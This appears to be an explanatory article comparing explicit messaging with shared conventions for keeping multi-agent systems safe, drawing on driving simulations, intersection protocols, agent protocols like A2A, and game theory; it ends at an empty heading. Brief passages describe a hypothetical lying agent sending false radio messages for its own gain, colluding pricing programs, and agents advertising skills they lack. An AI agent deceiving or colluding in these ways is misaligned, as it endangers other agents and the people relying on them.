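# Explicit coordination versus implicit convention in multi-agent safety

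## How agents harm one another by failing to coordinate

In a multi-agent system, several agents share one environment and each chooses its own actions. Examples include cars on a road, robots in a warehouse, and programs editing the same code. An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and picks actions, whether it learned to do so by trial and error or runs on a large language model. Agents that share an environment can harm one another and the people near them even when none of them aims to. They can collide, block each other's way, or together use up a resource that any one of them alone would not have exhausted.

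Designers have two broad remedies. With *explicit coordination*, agents avoid harm by exchanging messages about intentions, requests or commitments before or while they act. With an *implicit convention*, each agent follows a pattern of behaviour because it expects the others to follow it too, without sending messages at the time. Human drivers coordinate explicitly when they signal a turn and rely on a convention when they keep to one side of the road.

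### Two cars on a narrow road

Two cars approach each other on a road so narrow that both must swerve. Each can swerve to its own left or right. If both swerve left or both swerve right, they pass safely. Otherwise they collide head-on, which lowers each car's payoff by 10.

| | Second car goes left | Second car goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First car goes left | 0 | −10 |
| First car goes right | −10 | 0 |

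Game theorists call this a coordination game because the players gain by making compatible choices and can do so in more than one way. Both-left and both-right are each a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. The difficulty is that the payoffs favour neither equilibrium. If each driver tosses a coin, two of the four equally likely outcomes are crashes, so the cars crash half the time, for an average loss of 5. The risk stays the same if one driver commits to a side while the other still tosses a coin. If the first car goes right with probability p and the second with probability q, the chance of a crash is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is one half whenever q is one half, whatever p is.

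A single message removes the risk of a crash if both drivers understand it. One driver radios "I am going to my right", and the other goes right too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. But the message has to arrive before the cars meet, and both drivers have to mean the same side by "right". *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment on signals for driverless cars in which participants rated one combination, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as the best signal for "I am giving way" and also for "I will start moving".

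A keep-right convention also prevents collisions, even when drivers don't know where any other car is going (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026, *ConventionPlay*). The drivers need no radio, but they must already share the convention when they meet.

When two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, one must go and the other must wait, so a rule that has both do the same thing fails. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, they are in *deadlock*, a state in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed. A message can settle which car goes first, and so can a rule that distinguishes between them, such as priority for the car going uphill.

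### A newcomer and a liar

Two drivers who share both a radio and a rule can coordinate about equally well with either. The choice starts to matter when someone else arrives who may not share both.

Suppose the local cars all keep right and a car arrives from a country where everyone keeps left. This car is a *newcomer*, an agent that joins a group without having been trained or configured with it. It has the same goal as the locals, which is to pass safely. But if the cars rely on convention alone, every meeting between the newcomer and a local ends in a crash. The loss is 10, twice the average loss from choosing sides by coin toss, so conflicting conventions are worse than none. A message prevents the crash if the newcomer has a radio, understands the language and can change sides.

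Without a message, a local car still has a *safe fallback*, an action that avoids serious harm whatever the other agents do but reduces performance. Suppose it can stop on the shoulder for a loss of 1. Stopping is better than driving on only when the chance of meeting a left-keeper is above one in ten. If one car in twenty is a left-keeper, the locals do better to drive on and accept an average loss of 0.5 per meeting. The newcomer meets locals nineteen times in twenty and loses an average of 9.5 per meeting, so the mismatch harms a car in the minority much more than it harms a local.

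Suppose the new arrival lies. The payoff table gives it no reason to, since it loses as much in a crash as any other car, so it must want something the table leaves out. Say it gains by having the road to itself, and radios "wide load, stop on the shoulder" to every car it meets. Each car that believes the message loses 1 for no benefit. A group that ignores the radio and keeps right loses nothing to the lie, but it will also drive into the first real wide load. An agent willing to drive in the middle of the road can also break the keep-right convention without sending any message.

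The liar is a *misaligned agent*, meaning its aims conflict with the group's safety, so it may lie, free-ride or break rules. A newcomer may be well-meaning, while an agent that has been in the group from the start may be misaligned.

Hammond and colleagues tested on a small scale how well-meaning agents can fail when their conventions differ. They fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When placed in the same scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models before fine-tuning. The models were of the long-obsolete GPT-3.5 generation, so these rates don't describe current models. Training each model to follow its local rules more faithfully made the pair worse at coordinating, and that mechanism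 is more durable than the rates.

Larger driving simulations show that agents can share a convention and still collide. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a driving policy (the program that maps what a car observes to what it does) that had learned from human drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and ran it on a map of Boston. In one scene, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none of the four controlled cars reached its goal. All four ran the same policy, but the habit they shared was wrong for a road where traffic keeps right. Road geometry and local patterns of interaction mattered more overall than the side of the road. When the researchers mirrored the map of Singapore so that Boston-trained cars could keep right on it, success rates barely improved.

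### From talk to habit

Most real systems use both messages and conventions. They differ in how much the agents settle beforehand and how much they settle during the task.

Ways of coordinating range from free-form talk to learned habits that nobody ever stated. When two language-model agents negotiate in English over who will edit which file, almost nothing is fixed in advance except the language. Fixed signals, such as a horn or an indicator light, come next. The sender chooses when to signal, but the meaning is already set. *Agreed rules*, such as traffic priority, are further along. People or programs state them in words or code before acting, then follow them without further messages. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints. Many human players interpret those hints using a written set of rules called the H-group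 conventions. A hint is a fixed signal, and the written rules supply most of its meaning.

Agreed rules and habits can differ. German law gives priority at unmarked junctions to whoever comes from the right. *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, by Lee and Domeyer, summarises a study of real traffic which found that road users gave up that priority more readily when they arrived later or were turning right, and that cyclists disregarded the rule more often than drivers did. An automated car programmed with only the written rule would misjudge how these road users behave.

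Some behaviour falls between signal and habit because it informs others without being meant as a message. A driver may brake early for a pedestrian for comfort, and the pedestrian reads it as permission to cross. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this implicit communication, but their definition depends on intent, which is awkward to ascribe to a program. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, avoid this difficulty by looking at each agent's inputs and outputs. In their game, two or more pursuers chase a faster evader. With explicit communication, a pursuer outputs a message as well as a movement, and its teammate receives the message along with everyone's positions, whereas with implicit signals the teammate receives only the positions. Positions alone were enough for pursuers that learned together to catch an evader moving at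 twice their speed. The measured influence of one pursuer's position on another's behaviour reached 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 bits for rival methods.

Signals sent through actions need no separate channel, but they are ambiguous. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 publications, notes that an observer must tell a signal from ordinary movement, and that an action also used as a signal may do its main job less well. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, with each learning from reward. Wittner found no communication method that was best across MARL problems.

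Pedestrians and drivers rely heavily on implicit cues. Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Fewer than 1% of drivers honked or flashed their lights and about 4% made a hand gesture, while the pedestrians they questioned said they relied mostly on a car's speed, distance and braking. The roads had speed limits of around 50 km/h, and the researchers warn that gestures may be more common at low speeds or when two road users are stuck facing each other. In a diary study of motorway lane changes that Lee and Domeyer describe, 13% of the cues drivers reported using were explicit, such as indicators, while 42% came from movement and 45% from the surrounding context. These figures show that much coordination can happen without explicit messages. They are weaker evidence about machines, because drivers have few ways to signal,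 whereas an automated car could broadcast its planned path several times a second.

### How researchers test and measure it

The narrow road also shows why a standard way of testing agents can mislead. In *self-play*, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. In *cross-play*, the tester pairs agents that were trained or built separately. If J(a, b) is the average total reward when agent a meets agent b, then the self-play score of a is J(a, a), and the cross-play score of a and b is J(a, b). A keep-left car and a keep-right car each have a perfect self-play score of 0, but their cross-play score is −10, so testing each car only with copies of itself would not reveal the problem.

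Sriraman and colleagues turn this into a working definition. They record the score of every pair of agents in a population in a table called the cross-play matrix, then group agents that score similarly with the same partners. Each group is a convention, a set of mutually compatible strategies, and an adaptive agent may belong to several. This definition is based only on results, whereas the philosopher David Lewis's classic account of convention also requires the parties to expect conformity from one another.

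The gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with separately trained ones can be large. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) compare methods on Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which two players must share the cooking. On one layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with their own partners and 36 with partners from a separate training run. On another, the figures were 145 and −81. Recent language models that write the playing strategy as a program did far better, and strategies from Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196 on the first layout. A shared starting point can also close the gap. Wang and colleagues adapted five copies of one human-trained driving policy to a new city in independent runs, and the copies drove as well with each other as with themselves. However, each run kept its policy close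 to the same model of human driving, so the five policies were still closely related.

Three harms recur in such tests: collisions and deadlocks, as on a narrow road or a one-lane bridge, and *overuse*, which exhausts a shared resource such as a fishery. Many studies report only a total score or a success rate, which are poor measures of harm. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, Boston-trained cars failed to reach their goals in 57.7% of episodes in Singapore, but only 3.9% of episodes involved a collision. In most of the other failures, the car left the road or ran out of time.

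### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether their cooperation is wanted. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents with the same objective. *Conflict*, which the report defines broadly, occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at customers' expense.

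The requirement that agents share the same objective is strict. Two agents that each want the only prize have symmetrical aims but still conflict. The report argues that two automated cars on one road come close enough to meeting the requirement, because a crash would harm both far more than either could gain from risky overtaking. The newcomer that keeps left is therefore a case of miscoordination, and the car that lies is a case of conflict.

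Overuse usually counts as conflict too. Each fisher gains by taking a little more, so a convention of restraint is not self-enforcing like the convention of driving on the right, where a driver who deviates is the first to suffer. Restraint needs to become a *norm*, a convention whose breach other agents disapprove of or punish. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language-model agents shared fisheries, pastures and a river's capacity for pollution, even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

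Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents become better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, except when agents must decide in a split second or sending a message takes too many resources. Agents with conflicting aims, however, may do worse as they become more capable, because they pursue those aims more effectively. Evidence that messages or conventions work among cooperative agents does not necessarily apply to a group that includes a liar.

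Choosing between messages and conventions therefore comes down to four questions:

1. How much harm does each remove among agents that already know one another's ways?
2. What happens when the channel fails, or when a message contradicts a rule or what an agent is visibly doing? In one virtual-reality experiment that Lee and Domeyer report, 3 of 31 pedestrians crossed unsafely in front of a vehicle whose display signalled that it was yielding when it was not. Without the display, none did.
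3. What happens when well-meaning strangers join, with habits or languages of their own?
4. What happens when a misaligned agent joins, and can lie over the channel or exploit everyone else's good habits?

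## The case for exchanged messages

With a message, an agent can report something it found out a second ago, while a convention contains only what agents learned or agreed on before they met. Three groups of engineers base their case for safety on this difference: those who design intersections that grant cars permission to cross, those who advocate radio links between vehicles, and those who write the protocols AI agents use to delegate work to one another.

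### What a message adds to a habit

Messages can combine facts that are spread across several agents. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call a fact distributed knowledge when someone who knew everything the members of a group know could deduce it, even if no member can. One of their examples is deadlock. If four cars at a crossing each wait for the car on its right, each driver knows which car is in the way, but none knows that the four waits form a circle. Once the drivers report whom they are waiting for, any of them can work this out and offer to reverse. A habit of backing up after a random pause might also free them, but only by luck.

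A message can also break a tie that a convention cannot. A rule that gives priority to the uphill car doesn't help when two drivers meet at a level bridge. One driver can resolve the tie by signaling "you go first," as long as the other doesn't send the same message at the same time.

Messages can deal with cases that no rule foresaw. In *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025), Gao, Wu and colleagues argue that cars should send each other sentences. In their example, a car reports that it is slowing because a cyclist on the right shoulder looks unsteady. The sentence takes less than 100 bytes and conveys the hazard, the planned action and the reason for it, whereas brake lights would convey only that the car is slowing.

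Finally, messages can leave a record. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) describe a system in which all information between cars and the intersection passes through one channel that someone can monitor, which they count as an advantage. After a crash, an investigator could compare what a car requested, what it received permission to do and what it did. If the car had been following an implicit convention instead, the investigator would have only its movements to examine.

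### Reserving a path through an intersection

Dresner and Stone replace the traffic light with a program, the intersection manager, that takes reservations much as a hotel does. A separate program drives each car. A crossing has five steps:

1. The car calls ahead. Its request gives the time and speed at which it expects to arrive, the direction it wants to go, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
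2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of n × n tiles and simulates the car's path across them. At each time step it notes which tiles the car, plus a safety margin, would occupy. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates to full speed, then one at constant speed.
3. If both paths need a tile that another car has reserved for the same moment, the manager refuses. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation with a start time, an exit lane and the accelerations the car must follow.
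4. The car crosses as instructed and reports that it has finished. If it can't arrive on schedule, it cancels.
5. A refused car slows down and asks again after a pause of at most half a second. It may not enter without a confirmation, so if none comes, it stops at the line.

In simulation, this system almost eliminated waiting. With three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the average delay rose to only about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. In an earlier test with one lane each way, cars with reservations were delayed by less than a tenth of a second on average, in traffic that overwhelmed every simulated traffic light.

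Exchanging messages did not prevent deadlock, though. In the first version, cars could not accelerate inside the intersection, so a car that had slowed while waiting for permission crossed slowly, held its tiles longer and slowed the next car. With the whole intersection as a single tile, heavy traffic eventually stopped moving. Cars further back in a queue could also reserve tiles that the car at the front needed. Dresner and Stone had to change the manager's rules for granting requests to solve both problems.

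Human drivers can't send requests, so a manager that relied on messages alone would never let them through. Dresner and Stone therefore kept the traffic lights for them. The manager marks as taken every tile that a car with a green or yellow light might use, and automated cars facing a red light can reserve paths across the rest. When half the drivers were human, they waited no longer than at ordinary lights, and the automated cars waited slightly less. When only 5% were human, the manager gave a green light to one lane at a time. This cut the average delay sharply, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights.

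To test malfunctions, Dresner and Stone made one car stop dead in a busy intersection and counted how many crashed, including the first.

| Manager's response | Cars crashed, 3 lanes each way | Cars crashed, 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also broadcasts an emergency stop, which every car receives | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The pile-ups in the first row were so large because cars with reservations ignore other vehicles inside the intersection, where a planned near miss looks like an imminent crash. Relying on messages had removed the cars' ordinary caution. Most of the improvement came from the manager withholding permission, which made cars without reservations stop at the line. The emergency broadcast added a much smaller improvement. These figures are for a manager that learns of the crash immediately. A five-second delay did about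 as much harm as losing the broadcast altogether.

Dresner and Stone estimated that their system would reduce collisions at intersections by more than 80%. They relied on a US report that attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error, and assumed that automated driving would eliminate those accidents. Their simulation could not test that assumption, because it included only the malfunctions they triggered.

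### What agent protocols guarantee

Software agents have standard message formats too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another, including those run by different companies.

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an A2A exchange works. The first agent reads the second's "agent card", a file that lists its identity, skills, address and login requirements, then logs in and sends a request. The second agent either replies at once or opens a task. While working on it, the second agent can report progress or pause to ask for more information. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, so the first agent can find out whether the second has taken on a job and how it ended.

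The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees A2A, lists four things the protocol standardises: the card, the task, the message and the finished product. None of these is a claim on a shared resource, such as a reserved tile. Two agents about to edit the same file can use A2A to discuss who goes first, but they need another rule to enforce their decision.

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) compared the specifications of MCP, A2A and two other agent protocols. All four provided for secure transport but had gaps in how they handled sessions, identity, consent and auditing. None required a comprehensive audit trail, so agents that follow these protocols may leave no usable record of what they agreed.

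Lotfi and colleagues found that an agent can advertise skills it doesn't have, even when everyone follows the A2A specification and turns on every optional safeguard. A2A also checks identity only between neighbours, so if one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third, the third can't verify who originally asked. Engineers at the data company Eon report a similar problem in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026). A2A carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough information about sources for someone else to check an answer, though the engineers would still choose it again. These gaps matter most when a sender lies, but messages can also fail between honest agents.

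### The two generals

Halpern and Moses describe a classic problem in which two divisions of an army camp on hills overlooking an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends the message "attack at dawn". A can't count on B without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B can't count on A without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge B's acknowledgement, and so on.

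No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. It can't be zero, because B would not know of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it were lost. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other would then attack too. One fewer delivered message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

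The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact φ is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. If Eᵏφ means φ preceded by k repetitions of "everyone knows that", then Eᵏφ must be true for every k ≥ 1. Each delivered message raises the largest k for which Eᵏφ is true by at most one.

Halpern and Moses prove that if any message may fail to arrive, exchanging messages cannot create common knowledge. Agents can still get common knowledge from other sources. If they can all see the same clock, it is common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five. Licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means because they all learned it before they met.

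### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that near-certainty may not be enough even for agents less demanding than the generals, who insist on certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose action A or B.

Conditions are normal with probability 0.51 and special with probability 0.49. Under normal conditions, A is the right choice, and both players earn 2 if both choose it. Under special conditions, both earn 2 if both choose B, and a player who chooses A gets 0. Under either condition, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4.

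Only Lizzi learns which conditions hold. If they are special, her computer emails Joanna's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until a message gets lost. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, and each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

Suppose Joanna's computer has sent nothing. Either conditions are normal or Lizzi's first email got lost. If ε is 0.01, normal conditions are over 99% likely, so Joanna chooses A.

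Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent exactly one message. Either that message got lost or Joanna's confirmation did. The probability that it was Lizzi's is

z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is always slightly more than one half. If Lizzi's message got lost, Joanna has sent nothing and will choose A. Choosing B therefore earns Lizzi at most −4z + 2(1 − z) = 2 − 6z, which is less than −1, while choosing A earns 0. So Lizzi chooses A as well.

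The same reasoning then applies to Joanna after one message, to Lizzi after two, and so on. Even after a hundred confirmations, when both know that choosing B together would earn them 2 each, both choose A. The argument works only if each player relies on the other to follow every step, so it shows what perfectly rational players would do and is weaker evidence about how people or programs behave.

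### Timeouts, retries and a safe fallback

Engineers can reply that many safety problems don't require common knowledge. The generals must both attack or both stay put, but a car only needs to know that its tiles are free. The intersection manager reserves them before sending the confirmation, so a car that receives the confirmation can go even if the manager doesn't know it was received.

In Dresner and Stone's protocol, each side makes the more cautious assumption about delivery. The car assumes its request failed until it hears back, and the manager assumes its confirmation arrived and keeps the tiles clear. Losing either message delays the car, which asks again after a timeout, but does not cause a collision.

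When a message has to get through, the sender can repeat it until the receiver acknowledges it. If each attempt independently fails 1% of the time, three attempts in a row will all fail one time in a million. But failures often happen together, as when a radio breaks, so the actual risk can be much higher.

Agents can limit the risk of one acting without the other even when an opponent chooses which messages to destroy. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses a method that Varghese and Lynch devised for agents that exchange messages over R rounds. One agent picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each agent tracks how many levels of "I know that you know" it has reached, and acts only if that count is at least as high as the random number. The agents' counts never differ by more than one, so one acts without the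 other only if the counts differ and the random number equals the higher one. An opponent who fixes the losses in advance, without knowing the number, can cause this with probability at most 1/R.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can guarantee a lower risk under these conditions. Reducing the risk to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds. At 10 milliseconds per round, that is one second, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 25 metres.

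A safe fallback may also disappear once an agent has started to act. A car approaching the intersection can stop at the line, but stopping inside the intersection can be dangerous. Dresner and Stone first considered having every car brake when it received the emergency message, but decided against it because cars that would otherwise have cleared the intersection would become obstacles. Their manager can't cancel a reservation either, since drivers would have no incentive to acknowledge the cancellation.

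### Delay, bandwidth and adoption

Sending a message takes time. Gao and colleagues give delays of 1–2 milliseconds for a dedicated short-range car radio in light traffic, 3–10 for 5G and 10–100 for the older LTE standard. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 2.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. These figures cover only the radio link, and a car that communicates in sentences also needs time to compose and interpret them.

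Cars within range of one another share the available bandwidth, so each can send less as more cars join. Gao and colleagues calculate that raw sensor data and the internal features of neural networks far exceed practical limits, while short sentences and lists of detected objects fit. They also argue that sentences would work between different manufacturers' cars. Neural features can be subtly incompatible even between two networks of the same type, if their training data differed slightly. But sentences can be ambiguous, and Gao and colleagues assume that the machines share an ontology, meaning a common set of categories. Their argument covers what cars could tell each other, but measuring how many crashes such messages prevent requires driving simulations.

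The benefits also depend on how many others take part. Dresner and Stone concede that their system offers little advantage over traffic lights when many drivers are human. The system also needs equipment at every intersection, which VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, consider uneconomical in some places. For intersections with low to moderate traffic, *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes that cars negotiate directly with one another, which preserves many of the benefits without that equipment. Every car must still have the same protocol in advance.

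## The case for shared conventions

Most road users avoid one another without exchanging a message, as Lee and colleagues saw in three European cities. Supporters of conventions see negotiation as the exception. They argue that most everyday safety comes from agents predicting one another well enough to choose compatible actions without communicating.

### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of this idea in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold, and if it is common knowledge in the population that they hold:

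1. Everyone conforms to R. On a road, everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Each driver rounds a bend expecting oncoming cars to be on their own side.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. All drivers rank passing safely above crashing.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. No driver wants even a single car on the wrong side.
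5. Some other regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have served too. Everyone would prefer universal conformity to R′ if at least all but one followed it. Keeping left is such an alternative.

The fourth condition is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver gains by switching sides alone. It also requires that no driver want anyone else to switch, so nobody has to enforce the convention. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

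The need for common knowledge is a reason to prefer conventions. Drivers can have common knowledge of a rule because they all learned it before they met, but agents cannot create common knowledge by sending messages that might get lost.

Critics think Lewis requires too much of the participants. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. They follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. A trained driving policy raises a similar difficulty, since it may keep right without expecting anything.

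*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses a less demanding definition from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A pattern is a convention if agents reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, meaning mainly because others have done it before. This can be tested on any agent with an editable memory. If an experimenter replaces "hello" with "duck duck duck" in all the agent's memories of greetings, an agent that follows convention will start greeting people with "duck duck duck". The more memories the experimenter edits, the more likely the new greeting becomes.

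### Focal points

Before a precedent exists, agents need another way to pick the same option. Reasoning about payoffs does not help when the options are equally good. In John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's elaborate theory of rational choice, both players choose at random in such cases.

The economist Thomas Schelling found that people can often coordinate without communicating. He asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. In another of his puzzles, two people each write down a claim on $100 and receive what they claimed only if the claims total no more than $100. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 would be an equilibrium, yet 36 of 40 people asked for $50. Schelling called an option that stands out like this a focal point.

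Lewis used focal points to explain how conventions begin and last. A group first settles on an option by chance, by agreement or because it stands out, and each later success makes that option more prominent. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that noticing a prominent option gives nobody a reason to choose it unless others will choose it too. Prominence also depends on psychology and culture, so a designer cannot assume that two differently built programs will single out the same option.

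### When conforming pays

Suppose a driver meets others at random, and a share p of them keep right. Matching on the right is worth a, matching on the left is worth b, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Keeping right then earns pa on average, and keeping left earns (1 − p)b. Keeping right is better when

pa > (1 − p)b, or p > b/(a + b).

Suppose the cars' headlights suit driving on the right, so that matching there is worth 3 and matching on the left is worth 2. Keeping right is then the better choice if more than 2/5, or 40%, of drivers do it. If half the drivers keep right, keeping right is worth 1.5 on average and keeping left is worth 1, so drivers who can adjust will move to the right. As more of them do, keeping right becomes even more attractive. If only 30% keep right, keeping right is worth 0.9 and keeping left is worth 1.4, so the group drifts towards the left, although everyone would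 be better off if they all kept right.

If a mismatch is dangerous, with a payoff of −c instead of 0, the threshold becomes (b + c)/(a + b + 2c). For a crash with c = 10, that is 12/25, or 48%. The worse the crash, the closer the threshold moves to one half, and the less it matters which side is better in itself. A driver on a dangerous road therefore mainly needs to know which side most others use.

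### Learning the rules of the road

Drivers can learn a convention from their own encounters, without being told it. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau introduced a model in which agents repeatedly meet different partners and learn only from those meetings. The agents don't see what happens between others, and nobody announces a rule.

With Partha Mukherjee, they then placed 225 such agents on a 15-by-15 grid. In each round, every agent meets another from its neighbourhood and chooses left or right. Both earn 4 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. At first the agents choose roughly at random and earn 1.5 on average. Chance soon makes one side slightly more common, agents who choose it earn slightly more, and their learning rule makes them choose it more often.

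*Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) found that how quickly agents settled on a convention depended heavily on how they learned. Agents using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, took about 100 rounds. Agents using a method that adjusts faster when they are losing took about 1,000. Agents that estimated how often others chose each action, then picked the best reply, took about 50,000.

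In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau found that agents learning which side of the road to drive on agreed fastest when they had only four neighbours, probably because they met the same partners more often. The researchers had expected that small neighbourhoods might slow agreement by letting rival conventions form in different places. The agents settled on left and right about equally often. Adding one agent that always drove on the right did not change the speed of agreement, but adding two or more increased it. Even when one agent always drove on the left and another always drove on the right, all the learners ended up on the same side.

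The researchers counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5. Agents received 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so one meeting in ten could still be a mismatch at that threshold. Another common criterion is that 90% of agents choose the same action. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) traces this criterion to earlier work by James Kittock. If the other 10% choose the opposite action and agents meet at random, 18% of meetings are mismatches. Some mismatches occur because learning agents deliberately try the other option now and then. Either rate would be disastrous on a real road, so agents would have to learn in simulation and stop experimenting before they drove.

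A choice between left and right is much simpler than most driving. Abeywickrama and colleagues model a car turning at a T-junction, where each driver's best action depends on speed, distance and who is turning, and some combinations of actions are safe but cause delay. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) suggests that designers could let road rules develop in simulated traffic instead of hard-coding them.

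### Joining a convention by watching it

An agent trained in simulation may learn the opposite convention from the drivers it later meets on the road. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) showed that an agent needs only a few observations of the existing convention to avoid this mismatch.

In one traffic game, ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals. Each sees only nearby agents and the direction of its goal. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 5 for hitting another agent and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers had to phase in the collision penalty gradually because otherwise agents could get stuck never moving. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent did well with its training partners but worse in a group with the other convention.

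Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave the agent a few observations of the group it was about to join, each recording a situation and what one driver did in it. The agent still trained by playing with copies of itself, but its training objective had two parts:

training objective = reward in the game + λ × log-probability of the observed actions.

The number λ sets the weight of the observations. Twenty observations, two from each driver, were enough to steer the agent to the right convention, though far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone. The observations only had to show which of two workable conventions the group used, and the agent learned everything else through self-play.

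The method also worked in a game where a speaker names one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. In a hunting game, it led agents to a better convention than they found without it. Two players earned 5 each if they caught a stag together, or 1 for gathering a plant. Agents trained in the ordinary way did not learn to hunt together in any run, but agents that had observed a hunter often did.

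These results depend on the group already having a stable convention, and on the newcomer having an accurate simulation of the task and generalising from its observations as the group does. The economist Robert Sugden points out that any past record fits many patterns, including "keep right until today, then keep left". Agents that learn from precedent must already agree on which patterns to carry forward.

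### Two robots that share the turn

Conventions can also divide up work. In *reciprocal collision avoidance*, each robot observes the other's position and velocity and makes half the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision. If u is the smallest change in the robots' relative velocity that would keep them apart for the next few seconds, one robot adds u/2 to its velocity and the other subtracts u/2, so their relative velocity changes by u.

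Neither robot sends a message, but each relies on the other to make its half of the turn. If each assumed that the other would do nothing, both would make the whole turn. They would then have more room than they needed, turn back, and be on a collision course again.

Two square robots, each a metre wide, are heading straight at each other, each moving at 1 metre per second, with 10 metres between them. They have five seconds to move a metre apart sideways. If both follow the convention, each can drift aside at 10 centimetres per second and they will just clear each other.

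If the second robot takes none of the turn and the first never checks, the first moves only half a metre and they collide. If the first robot keeps checking, it works out at each update how much sideways speed is still missing and adds half of that, leaving the rest to the second. After n evenly spaced updates, the remaining overlap is 1/2ⁿ metres. Five updates leave about 3 centimetres and ten leave about 1 millimetre, which an ordinary safety margin would cover. The first robot ends up making nearly the whole turn, part of it late.

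Frequent updates can therefore make up for a partner that does nothing, if there is enough time and room, but may not make up for one that steers into the robot's path. The half-and-half rule also leaves a tie when robots meet exactly head-on, since turning left and turning right require equally large changes, so the robots still need a convention about which side to take.

### Speed, and cover for unlisted cases

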